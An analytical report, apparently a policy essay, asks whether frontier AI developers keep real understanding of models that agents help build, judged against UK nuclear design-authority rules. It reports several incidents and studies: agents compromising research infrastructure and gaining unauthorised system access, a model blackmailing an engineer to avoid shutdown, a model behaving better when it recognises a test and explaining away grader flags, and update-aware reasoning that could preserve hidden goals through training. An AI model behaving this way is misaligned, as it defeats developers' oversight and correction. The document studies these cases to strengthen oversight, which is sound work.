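People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI states that they decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and its actions in summer 2026 support this. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August, it restricted where staff could run its new Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. These cases do not show how much the decision-makers relied on AI systems to find and explain the problems.

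A developer also makes many smaller decisions about what ships, because every change merged into the codebase can affect a later model. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is clearly useful, but using it means that one copy of Claude can check a change that another copy wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck, but it has not published how thoroughly its engineers read the changes they approve.

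### A trial of learning with AI help

The best experimental evidence on understanding comes from people learning something new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for Anthropic with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They all had to complete short coding tasks with Trio. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could see their code and write the answer, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used.

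The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. This difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation is large for an experiment of this kind. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill participants would most need for catching an AI system's mistakes. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

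Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task, or kept asking the assistant to fix errors, tended to score below 40%. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, typically scored 65% or more. But each group was small, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have preferred to ask questions.

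The trial is only a partial guide to what happens at a frontier developer. It lasted about an hour and tested people straight afterwards, whereas an engineer might work on the same training pipeline for years. Most participants were junior, and the assistant answered in a chat window instead of working alone for hours, as an agent can. The trial therefore probably underestimates the effect of agents on understanding, since participants at least had to use the assistant's answers themselves. But a senior engineer who already understands training code has much less to learn from writing more of it.

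### What engineers report about their own work

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them in depth and examined internal data on how they used Claude Code. On average they used Claude for about 60% of their work, but most felt they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Some worried that relying on Claude could erode the coding skills they needed to check its work, a problem the researchers called a "paradox of supervision".

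The survey recorded people's beliefs about their skills, which can be unreliable, and did not test the skills themselves. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower, and noted METR's finding that developers' estimates of this kind can be too high. People who misjudge their speed may also misjudge how well they understand their code.

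Comments that Anthropic published from internal discussions in 2026 suggest that for some employees the problem has grown. One had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company chose these quotations, so they cannot show how common the feeling is, but they do illustrate how an engineer can work productively through agents for weeks and discover how little they understand only when something fails.

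Staff may also be learning less from one another. OpenAI reported fewer questions in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Fewer researchers with broken experiments came to the office hours that several teams held, and one team stopped holding them. This is largely good news, because agents have become very good at fixing such problems. But a researcher who asked a colleague for help might also have learned why the infrastructure worked as it did, and the colleague might have learned what others were trying to do. An Anthropic employee similarly called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". The nuclear regulator's advice to capture key individuals' informal knowledge relies on colleagues talking to each other enough to find out who knows what.

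### Can engineers understand more by writing less?

Staff who direct agents may plausibly end up understanding more of the whole system. An engineer who once spent a month on one component can now work on several in the same time and see how they interact. Anthropic's 2025 survey found people taking on work outside their specialism, such as server engineers building user interfaces. The company's later account also describes staff working across a wider range of areas than before. People with this wider view are more likely to notice the interacting changes that INSAG-19 warned about.

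In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Experts presumably give clearer instructions and recognise sooner when an answer is wrong. This finding gives engineers a practical reason to keep learning, but it does not show that working through agents maintains their knowledge, because most of the experts in the study probably learned their subject before agents existed.

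AI can also explain code on request, and the 2025 survey found this to be one of the most common ways Anthropic's staff used it. Suppose an engineer asks about an unfamiliar reward check, and the agent replies that it gives no reward to answers shorter than 20 words. The engineer can confirm this in a minute by running the check on a 19-word answer, whereas working it out from the code might have taken an hour. But if the engineer asks why the limit is 20, the agent may have to guess. The limit could have come from a careful experiment, or another agent could have picked it because it was a round number. The agent will usually offer a plausible reason, but the engineer can't test that as easily as the rule itself.

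It would also be unfair to compare today's staff with engineers who understood everything, because no one person understood the whole of a large codebase even before AI wrote any of it. The engineers whose bugs Claude's reviewer later caught had misunderstood parts of their own work. But somebody had usually thought through each part while writing it, so colleagues could ask that person about it. When agents write the code, there may be nobody to ask unless someone has studied what the agents produced.

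### Where the working knowledge sits

When agents do much of the work, practical knowledge of a model is spread across several places. People can consult most of them, but none is complete.

| Place | What it holds | What a person can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff memory | Goals, major decisions, experience of what went wrong | Why the company chose an approach, as long as those involved are still there and studied the matter themselves |
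| Commit history | Each saved change to the code, with its date, author and a short note | Exactly what changed, but often little about why |
| Agent transcripts | The instructions an agent received, the commands it ran, what came back and the reasons it wrote down | How the work unfolded, if the company kept the transcript and someone has time to read it |
| Experiment logs | Settings, measurements and errors from each run | What happened, but usually not why anyone tried it or what they concluded |
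| Model weights | Whatever the model learned in training | Very little by direct reading, though researchers can test and partly interpret the model |

An engineer could use these records together to investigate the release case, in which nobody knows why the new model fails a safety test less often. The commit history might include a change to the test with the note "remove false failures". The transcript might show that the agent had read 50 failed answers, decided that 12 were acceptable, and written a rule to exclude answers like them. The experiment log would contain the scores from before and after the change. The engineer could then run the old version of the test on the new model and read the 12 answers.

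That would settle the matter fairly well, perhaps in an afternoon, but only if the company had kept the transcript and the old test, and the engineer suspected the count was wrong. The engineer would also need to be able to judge whether the 12 answers were acceptable, which they can't learn from any record. If they had another agent read the transcript and report back, they would save time but would again be relying on a summary.

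Transcripts deserve particular care because they could be a better record than human developers have left. Engineers seldom write down every option they considered, while an agent's commands and their results can be saved automatically. The commands are reliable evidence of what the agent did, but its written reasoning is weaker evidence of why, since a model can leave out something that influenced its choice.

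Some of the knowledge may not exist in any form a person can read. A Claude model that writes good training code draws on skill stored in its weights, and may choose a sound setting without recording why. Staff could then keep using a method that works without knowing what it depends on, much as the original Fogbank workers relied on an impurity they did not know about. Staff would notice the gap if the company replaced the model with a newer one that made a different choice.

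### What nobody has measured

No frontier developer appears to have published a test of how much its staff understand of their own training pipelines. The available evidence is related but measures other things. The trial by Shen and Tamkin tested comprehension in engineers learning a small library. Anthropic's surveys asked frontier staff for their impressions, and METR's interviews at the company were part of a study of speed. One of the three measures Anthropic introduced in September 2026 concerns how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems. A company could do well on that measure by recording every action and stopping the harmful ones, even if few of its engineers could explain the code the agents wrote.

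*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how far companies automate AI research and how this affects oversight. It argues that existing data, mostly from tests of what models can do, may not show whether people's ability to oversee the work is keeping pace. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Those companies have little reason to start by disclosing what their staff do not know.

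An assessor could test staff understanding directly by picking 20 recent changes to the reward code at random and asking the engineer responsible for each one to explain it without AI help. The engineer would also predict the effect of changing a particular value, and the assessor could run the code to check. Repeating the exercise on code that people wrote by hand in 2023 would show whether understanding has declined or was always patchy. The test would give little evidence of whether the company understands the weights, but it would show whether it understands the part of its design written in readable form. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and they would be well placed to run this test.

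## Would an AI system count as staff, a contractor or a tool?

Under current guidance from the nuclear regulator, ONR, a frontier developer's own model would count as a tool. It could not be staff or an embedded contractor, because ONR reserves those roles for people. It could not be a contractor or a responsible designer either, because both are outside parties with duties under a contract. A rival's model would reach the developer as part of a contractor's service. The label matters because a licensee can count what its staff and embedded contractors know towards its core safety capability, but not what a responsible designer knows. A tool is only something whose output people have to check.

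Suppose a developer has an agent that has looked after its reward code for a year. The agent reads every proposed change, keeps notes on past decisions and answers engineers' questions within seconds. If an inspector asked who at the company understood the reward code, most of the engineers would name the agent. To judge whether the company understood its own design, the inspector would have to decide whether the agent's understanding counted as the company's.

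### Staff and embedded contractors

Licence condition 12 allows only suitably qualified and experienced persons to do work that may affect safety. In its guidance on the condition, ONR says that safety depends on "the individuals who design, construct, operate, maintain, modify and decommission" the plant. An AI system is not a person in law, so on a literal reading the condition excludes it from this work.

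ONR defines embedded contractors largely by how the licensee treats them. Once they have gone through the licensee's onboarding and competence checks and learned its culture, they can act as intelligent customer for other people's work. A developer could say much of this about the reward-code agent. The company gave it instructions, access rights and a guide to the codebase, and engineers tested it on old changes before giving it new ones. Its training may have included documents about how the company wants it to behave, which is a more direct way of teaching a culture than an induction course. If ONR changed "individuals" to "individuals or systems", the agent might well meet the written definition.

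It would still fit badly, because a competence assessment uses past work to judge how someone will handle new work. An assessor who has watched an engineer handle ten changes well assumes that the engineer will cope with the eleventh, or will realise that it is unusual and ask for help. That assumption is fair for people but less reliable for agents, which can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, so a thousand of them would have to count as a singleton in a vulnerability assessment.

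If a licensee relies on staff seconded from its parent company, ONR also wants assurance that they cannot go back, singly or as a group, unless the licensee has arranged for others to take over. When AI systems do the work, a developer that retires one model and switches to the next replaces the whole workforce at once. The new model may be better at nearly everything but lack an ability that nobody had noticed in the old one.

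A developer that wanted to treat agents as staff would therefore have to assess each model version separately for each role, record the results in its baseline, and start again at every update. Much of this would be worth doing anyway. ONR can notify a licensee that a "duly authorised person", someone formally appointed to a safety role, is unfit, and the licensee must then stop that person acting in the role. A regulator could do the same with a model version. But ONR also expects contractors on a licensed site to know that they share legal accountability for the safety of their work. An engineer who approves a change knows they may one day have to explain it to an inquiry, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for an agent.

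### Contractors and responsible designers

ONR defines a contractor as an organisation or individual that provides a product or service under a commercial contract and is external to both the licensee and its parent company. A developer's own model does not meet this definition, because the developer has no contract with it and it does not belong to an outside firm. Moving the model into the parent company would not make it a contractor, because a contractor must be external to the parent company too.

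If the developer pays a rival for the use of a coding agent, the rival is the contractor and the agent is part of what it supplies. The developer would have to choose the supplier for its competence, examine its quality arrangements, monitor its performance and formally accept the work. A rival is unlikely to show its training records to a competitor, so the developer would probably have to do most of its checking on the agent's output.

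The developer would then have a long list of checks to make on a rival's agent that did a tenth of the work, and no equivalent list for its own agent that did the rest. An inspector would hardly accept that, since ONR holds a licensee accountable for the safety of everything it does. But the guidance does have this gap, because ONR wrote it on the assumption that work comes either from people inside the company or from outside firms.

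An agent cannot be a responsible designer, even if it knows the detail better than anyone on the staff, because a responsible designer has a contractual duty to keep up its knowledge and an agent cannot owe a duty. The developer could instead give the duty to a team of engineers who used the agent as their main tool. That seems workable, and it would be the nearest thing to a responsible designer that a developer could have in-house. The engineers would need to know enough about the reward code to carry out the duty.

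ONR also expects the contract to ensure that a responsible designer has no conflict of interest with the licensee's operations function, presumably so that the designer does not go easy on the people who run the plant. At a frontier developer, the closest equivalent to a designer with this conflict would be an agent whose work the product team could steer towards an earlier release. A model that helps to build its successor might also have a stake in the design itself, which ONR's wording does not cover because firms that design cooling pumps do not have one in the relevant sense.

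### A model that helps to build its successor

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can take its successors into account. Højmark and Newman, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, were reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, when they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and it factored this into its decision. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke the behaviour, which they call "update-aware reasoning".

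This is limited evidence, because GLM-5.3 was taking tests rather than building a successor, and it reasoned this way only some of the time. It also seems to have been protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. The researchers worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well throughout training so that the training left those goals unchanged, and pursue them after release.

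Even the benign version would cause trouble for a design authority. Suppose an engineer asks the reward-code agent to penalise long answers. The agent reasons that future models ought to explain dangers fully, so it exempts safety warnings from the penalty. The company might well have agreed if asked, but nobody there made the decision, and the commit note reads only "penalise long answers". A design authority relying on that note would not know about the exemption or the reason for it.

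A model can also influence its successors without reasoning about them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies specify for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. The companies present these specifications as provisional, and OpenAI writes its own for up to three months ahead. If Forethought is right, a developer that looked only for deliberate interference would miss much of what one model passes on to the next.

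Conflict-of-interest rules work for people partly because people usually know their own interests, and an employer can require a declaration. A developer cannot rely on a declaration from a model, and reading the model's reasoning may not reveal its interests either. Højmark and Newman think update-aware reasoning probably grew out of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its trainers or testers will score it. The metagaming OpenAI found late in the training of one of its models was so elaborate that the company struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

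Human researchers also have opinions about what the next model should be like, and they build some of those opinions into it. Their colleagues know who they are and can argue with them. To have a comparable check on agents, a developer would have to search its training transcripts for update-aware reasoning, as the Apollo researchers recommend, and have people or an unrelated model review any change that will shape the next model.

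### How engineers qualify a software tool

Engineers have used software to write software for decades. A compiler translates an engineer's code into instructions that a processor can run, and a faulty compiler could put an error that isn't in the engineer's code into a reactor's protection system. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), published by the regulator ONR, explains how a licensee should "qualify" such tools, or show that they are dependable enough for the job.

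How much evidence a tool needs depends on how badly it could affect the finished software and how likely another tool or process is to catch its mistakes. The expectations for compilers are strict. The licensee should validate the compiler and define which errors it can detect. Engineers should write only in a safe subset of the programming language and use one version of the compiler for everything. If they switch to a new version, they must retest all the software unless they can show that the resulting machine code is unchanged.

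For tools in general, a qualification is valid for only one version. Any revision requires an analysis of what has changed and how much of the qualification the licensee must repeat. Nobody should use a tool outside its declared functions without first justifying that use, and the development records should include the tool's settings.

A developer could fairly easily meet some of these expectations for the reward-code agent by keeping the model version fixed, recording the instructions and settings for each task, and examining the effects of every update before adopting it. Declaring the agent's functions would be harder, because a general-purpose agent is useful mainly for handling requests nobody listed in advance. The retesting rule would be very expensive to follow literally. An agent may also write different code when it gets the same request twice, so validating it once provides less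 assurance about its later output than validating a compiler would.

The more promising route is ONR's allowance for mistakes that something else will catch. If every change the agent writes goes through checks strong enough to find its errors, the agent itself needs less supporting evidence. ONR accepts weaker tools for maintenance and diagnosis on similar terms, as long as the licensee shows that the tool cannot "unintentionally undermine" the safety function. The word "unintentionally" suits a tool that can only malfunction. A developer would also have to consider whether its agent could do harm in pursuit of some goal, which would call for the kind of precautions ONR describes under computer security.

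Treating the agent as a tool makes the legal position simple but places the greatest demands on staff. Whatever the agent appears to know about the reward code does not count towards the company's capability until a person can use it, just as nuclear site staff would not tell an inspector that their compiler understands the protection system. The company also needs people who understand the code well enough to know when the tool has gone wrong.

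### Instruments that the buyer cannot see inside

Nuclear licensees also rely on devices that they did not design and whose inner workings they may not be able to examine. A modern pressure sensor, for example, may contain a small processor running its manufacturer's software. ONR calls such an instrument a "smart device". The licensee has to justify using it, even though the manufacturer sells it to many industries and regards the source code as a trade secret.

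ONR's answer has two parts. One is "production excellence", evidence that the manufacturer developed the device well, from specification to testing, under a sound quality system. Assessors in Britain usually compare the manufacturer's methods with IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The licensee has to explain why any gap they find does not matter, or compensate for it. The other part is "independent confidence building", in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished product, preferably using different methods. If they find many faults, the evidence about production is also in doubt.

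The depth of the examination depends on how important the device is to safety. ONR puts equipment into three classes, class 1 being the most important. For a class 3 device, a licensee may do without the source code if it does more testing of other kinds. For class 2, ONR normally expects independent analysis of the code. If the licensee has made every reasonable attempt to obtain the code and failed, statistical testing may be an acceptable substitute.

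In practice the checking can involve several layers. At Hinkley Point C, the responsible designer audited an assessment of the production excellence of a class 1 smart device, the licensee oversaw the designer, and specialist inspectors from ONR observed that oversight by video link (ONR, 2021). The inspectors had to satisfy themselves that the licensee could tell a good audit from a bad one, but they did not have to take the device apart themselves.

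If a device fails once in 10,000 demands on average, the chance that it will pass *n* independent statistical tests in a row is 0.9999 to the power *n*. That chance drops below 5% after about 30,000 tests. A licensee therefore has to run about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000, or about 46,000 to be 99% confident. ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the best figure that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Without a thorough justification, the licensee should assume that the system will fail about three times in ten.

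ONR's approach to smart devices is the closest precedent for a frontier model, because it assesses an opaque product using evidence of both how it was made and what independent examiners found. It does not carry over easily, partly because ONR's flexibility depends on a smart device doing one limited job and its user being unable to add functions. A general-purpose agent has no such limits. If agents had done much of the work of producing the model, the evidence about production would also be circular, since the developer would be citing the agents' work as grounds for trusting a model they had helped to make.

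The arithmetic of testing holds only if the device behaves in tests as it does in use, and some models, unlike a pressure sensor, can distinguish the two. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, though, 30,000 clean results on recognisable tests would be weak evidence of how the model will behave on the next task.

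A developer could still borrow the approach for narrow jobs. It could freeze one version of a model, give it fixed instructions, and use it only to flag changes to the reward code that might alter a score. Engineers could plant known faults among thousands of ordinary changes and count how many the model missed. They could also draw the test cases from real work, so that little would distinguish them from ordinary changes. Used this way, the model would be much more like a pressure sensor than a colleague, and the developer could make a respectable case for it.

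### What regulators have said about AI

Nuclear regulators have so far considered AI mainly as something to install in a plant. In 2023, ONR piloted a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and industry worked through two possible uses of AI together. According to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), the recommendations included introducing AI in phases to build experience and stating clearly what it offers over older technology.

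ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a larger project that followed. The participants, who included the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, the Hinkley Point C licensee and Rolls-Royce's submarine business, examined two uses of machine learning to interpret and classify images. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with the existing rules, and concluded that goal-setting regulation suits AI well. It acknowledged that AI may fail in unfamiliar ways and that experts do not yet agree on how to assure it. It suggested that a licensee might need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation. Some of the project's main lessons concerned technical skills and competence.

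ONR says that these findings are not a formal regulatory position. Even if they were, they would do little to settle the status of the reward-code agent, because they concern software that does one job, sorting images, and does not design anything. The sandbox does suggest that ONR would try to fit an unfamiliar system into its existing framework before writing a new one.

In 2024 ONR also published joint principles for AI with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. The principles base the degree of control on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, starting from established nuclear safety practice. An agent that writes reward code with little supervision would rank high on both. Adelard, a safety consultancy that has done research for ONR, says that studying the algorithms alone is not enough to understand AI's risks, because the organisation around them also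 affects how the whole system behaves.

The Ministry of Defence comes closer to addressing who has to understand what. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, puts into practice ethical principles that the department had adopted two years earlier. One requires the relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and another requires human responsibility for such systems to be clear. How much understanding is appropriate is open to argument, but the Ministry expects people to have it.

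### Can knowledge held by an AI system count as the organisation's own?

ONR wants design knowledge to be "practically and easily available to the licensee" throughout the life of the plant, which supports counting the reward-code agent as staff. By that measure, the agent does better than most archives and many colleagues, because it answers at any hour, does not retire and has read every file. If it is the developer's own model running on computers that the developer controls, no other company can buy it or take it away. ONR asks licensees to plan for the loss of a responsible designer, but this developer would not face that risk until it chose to withdraw the model.

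ONR also describes core safety capability as "knowledge, experience and resources", which covers more than people. A Western European Nuclear Regulators Association standard that ONR relies on calls for competent "staff and resources" to understand the plant. An AI agent is clearly a resource. Licensees already depend on outside designers for detail, and it seems inconsistent to allow that but object when a company consults a model it owns.

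However, the comparison with outside designers supports the other side more. ONR wants the ability to judge the designer's work to be held in-house, and the designer's own knowledge cannot supply that. Owning an AI agent does not give a developer this ability if the developer relies on the agent to check its own work.

The appeal to "resources" is weak for a similar reason. The European standard calls for resources in addition to competent staff, so they cannot replace staff. ONR's guide on the nuclear baseline quotes a version that mentions only "sufficient competent staff". The same guide describes the baseline as a formal expression of the "people safety case" and requires an intelligent customer to "own the outputs" of the work it buys, which is hard to do if it can only repeat the answers it is given.

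Another obstacle is that a licensee must be the controlling mind behind its own safety decisions. In an appendix to its guide on intelligent customers, ONR explains a related idea from English case law, the "directing mind". In a 1957 case, the courts treated the state of mind of a company's directors and managers as that of the company, and in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972) they asked whether the person at fault had been acting *as* the company rather than merely for it. Suppose the executive in the release case approves a model because an agent recommended it, but cannot say why the recommendation was right. The company is still responsible, but nobody whose mind the law would treat as the company's has weighed the reasons.

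The most practical objection is that the developer would be relying on the system it was trying to judge. Something like this happened to peralice, whose benchmark showed almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most environments. An automatic grader had flagged some of the model's attempts, but the model explained them so convincingly that the grader seemed to be wrong. In fact, the numbers in the explanation differed slightly from those in the code, enough to change what the code did. peralice discovered this because peralice had the code and could read it. Someone with only the model's explanation would have wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms.

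Whether an agent's answer counts as the organisation's own knowledge should depend on what the answer is based on. If the agent justifies the reward check's 20-word minimum by pointing to an experiment from March, an engineer can open the log and see whether it supports that figure. That knowledge should count as the organisation's own, because it was already in the company's records and the agent just found it. If the agent can offer only its opinion that 20 is sensible, the company has received advice. The advice may be excellent, but it should count no more than a responsible designer's would.

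If a plant needs two different systems to perform one of its most important safety functions and one of them is computer-based, ONR wants the other not to be. For the few changes that matter most, such as those to the rewards for honesty, a developer could likewise require at least one check that does not depend on any AI model.

The drawbacks of this approach will grow as agents improve. An engineer who insists on understanding a change before approving it will sometimes delay or reject a good one, and if the agent is right far more often than the engineer, the company may end up with a slightly worse model. ONR's concession to licensees reduces this problem, since the engineer needs only enough knowledge to question the agent and recognise a bad answer. The nuclear industry has not had to find out how much knowledge that takes when the agent is better than every engineer at the company.

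## Could a frontier developer show that it has a design authority?

A frontier developer could show an inspector some of what a design authority needs. Its staff can usually say what they wanted a model to do and describe the main experiments behind its training. They would struggle to explain many of the small choices that AI agents made, and nobody can yet predict a model's behavior from its design. It is also unclear whether anyone below top management has formal power to reject a change to training.

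ONR lists eight kinds of knowledge that a design authority should have "as a minimum". It wrote the list for nuclear plant, but most of it is easy to adapt to a trained model.

| Knowledge ONR expects | Equivalent for a trained model | How far a developer could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the design is as it is | Reasons for the choice of data, rewards and training methods | Well for major choices, poorly for many small ones |
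| The experiments and research behind it | Trial training runs and comparisons between methods | Fairly well, if staff can interpret the results themselves |
| Design inputs | The intended behaviour, safety goals, legal requirements and expected uses | Well |
| Design outputs | The weights, plus limits on how anyone may run the model | Partly |
| Calculations, and the ability to reproduce them | No true equivalent; repeated training runs and tests come closest | Poorly |
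| How designers verified the design | Safety tests, pass marks, and evidence that the tests measure the right thing | Partly |
| Assumptions made at every step | For example, that safe behaviour in conversation carries over to work with software tools | Partly, and often only after a failure |
| Lessons from operation | Incidents, user reports and what the company changed as a result | Fairly well for recording them, less well for fixing the cause |

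### Requirements, limits and lessons

The design inputs are the easiest of the eight to show. Anthropic has a written constitution that describes how Claude should behave and why, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* how they turned it into training data. They split the constitution into sections, generated difficult problems that users might bring to Claude, and had Claude rewrite its answers to fit the relevant section. An inspector could follow a requirement from the constitution to the examples meant to teach it. The requirements are much vaguer than those for a pump, though. Engineers can measure whether a pump delivers 500 litres a second, but two careful people may disagree about whether an answer is honest.

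Design outputs include operating limits, such as the highest safe temperature in a reactor. A model needs limits too, and events in summer 2026 suggest one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfigured test environment at another company let them reach the internet. A sensible limit would be never to run a model without those safeguards on a machine with internet access. Staff could easily have stated that rule, but they also needed to know whether the other company's machines had internet access.

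The same incidents test how well a developer learns from operation. Anthropic blamed weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It changed some of its practices within about a month and planned an independent review by METR. But it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and had not managed to remove them before the incidents. A nuclear design authority would at least ask whether the company had restricted the models' use to allow for these faults.

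Assumptions are harder to list, because people may not notice that they are making them. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, an approach that had worked for models people mostly chatted with. But Claude 4 could also use software tools and act on its own, and in fictional tests it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was that safety training had not covered this kind of use. A design authority that kept a list of assumptions about operating modes, as ONR expects, might have asked about tool use before training started.

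### What takes the place of calculations

Before anyone builds a reactor, engineers can calculate how hot its fuel will get if a pipe breaks. Other engineers can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer. Nobody can calculate in advance how honest a model will be, so a developer has to train the model and then test it.

Repeating a training run is a much weaker check than repeating a calculation. Two runs with the same code and data will usually produce slightly different weights, because the chips may add up long lists of numbers in a different order. A full run also costs far too much to repeat. Staff can repeat parts of it on smaller models, but then they have to assume that the result holds for the large one. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how their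 methods scale.

The argument therefore has to rest mostly on tests, and the design authority needs to know how each test relates to the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's blackmail test after training on thousands of invented scenarios much like it. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Someone who saw only the blackmail scores would think the two models were about equally safe. Anthropic could explain the difference because it knew which models had trained on the scenarios. A company whose agents assembled the data without recording where it came from might not be able to explain such a difference.

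### The old gap: predicting behaviour from the design

The lack of a calculation is an old problem, and it would exist even if people had written every line of code and remembered the reason for it. Researchers have become quite good at using experiments to find out which parts of the training caused a behaviour, but they often cannot explain why those parts had that effect.

The investigation of the blackmail problem is a good example. Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible causes. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with habits from pre-training. In the last case, Claude would be treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in fiction often do. There was some evidence for this in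 one scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was given another name than when it was called Claude.

The researchers then compared sets of training data. About 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it down to about 1%. A set 28 times smaller did equally well, even though in its examples a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. When the researchers left out the final step in producing this small set, in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

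A design authority could use these results because they show which step matters most, so an engineer would know not to remove it to save money. But Kutasov and colleagues write that they "don't fully understand" why documents about the constitution teach it better than conversations do. They also don't know which features of their fictional stories about well-behaved AIs are necessary. They accept that these gaps limit their ability to predict what the techniques will do in new settings, whereas an engineer who understands why a thicker pipe resists more pressure can calculate the strength of an untested thickness.

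Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports a similar puzzle. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. Deleting the examples that display a bad habit is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. The researchers studied a Gemini model's habit of denying that the year was really 2026. They trained the model on 10,000 prompts, with answers written by a more capable Gemini model that had the same habit. For 734 of the prompts, either the Gemini answer or an alternative answer from another company's model mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts made almost no difference, but keeping them and using the alternative answers removed the habit.

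The researchers do not know what in the remaining data makes the habit persist. The other answers may contain mild, unnoticed versions of it, or the model may generalize from them to a kind of assistant that also has the habit.

The effect of a change can also depend on an earlier stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about their intended character, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models ended up with different values, and a reviewer who looked only at the later stage would have found nothing to explain this. Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected otherwise. It is a little alarming that a leading developer's specialists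 could be wrong about which stage of training made their model safe, although they did find out by experiment. They caution that the finding may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might one day close this gap. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into parts people can interpret, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular incidents. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" by December 2025.

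Both teams are still trying to understand models. Lindsey's main reason for the change is that present safety work urgently needs interpretability. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For a design authority, though, the change means that two of the best-placed teams in the world will not soon produce a full account of how a model works.

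Some researchers are trying to make the subject more mathematical. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The paper notes that qualitative arguments still dominate discussion of the subject. If the method works for frontier models, a design authority could ask for measurements instead of the opinions it gets now.

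### The new gap: knowing why somebody made a choice

The other gap is new. An agent can now make a design choice without any person knowing about it or the reason for it.

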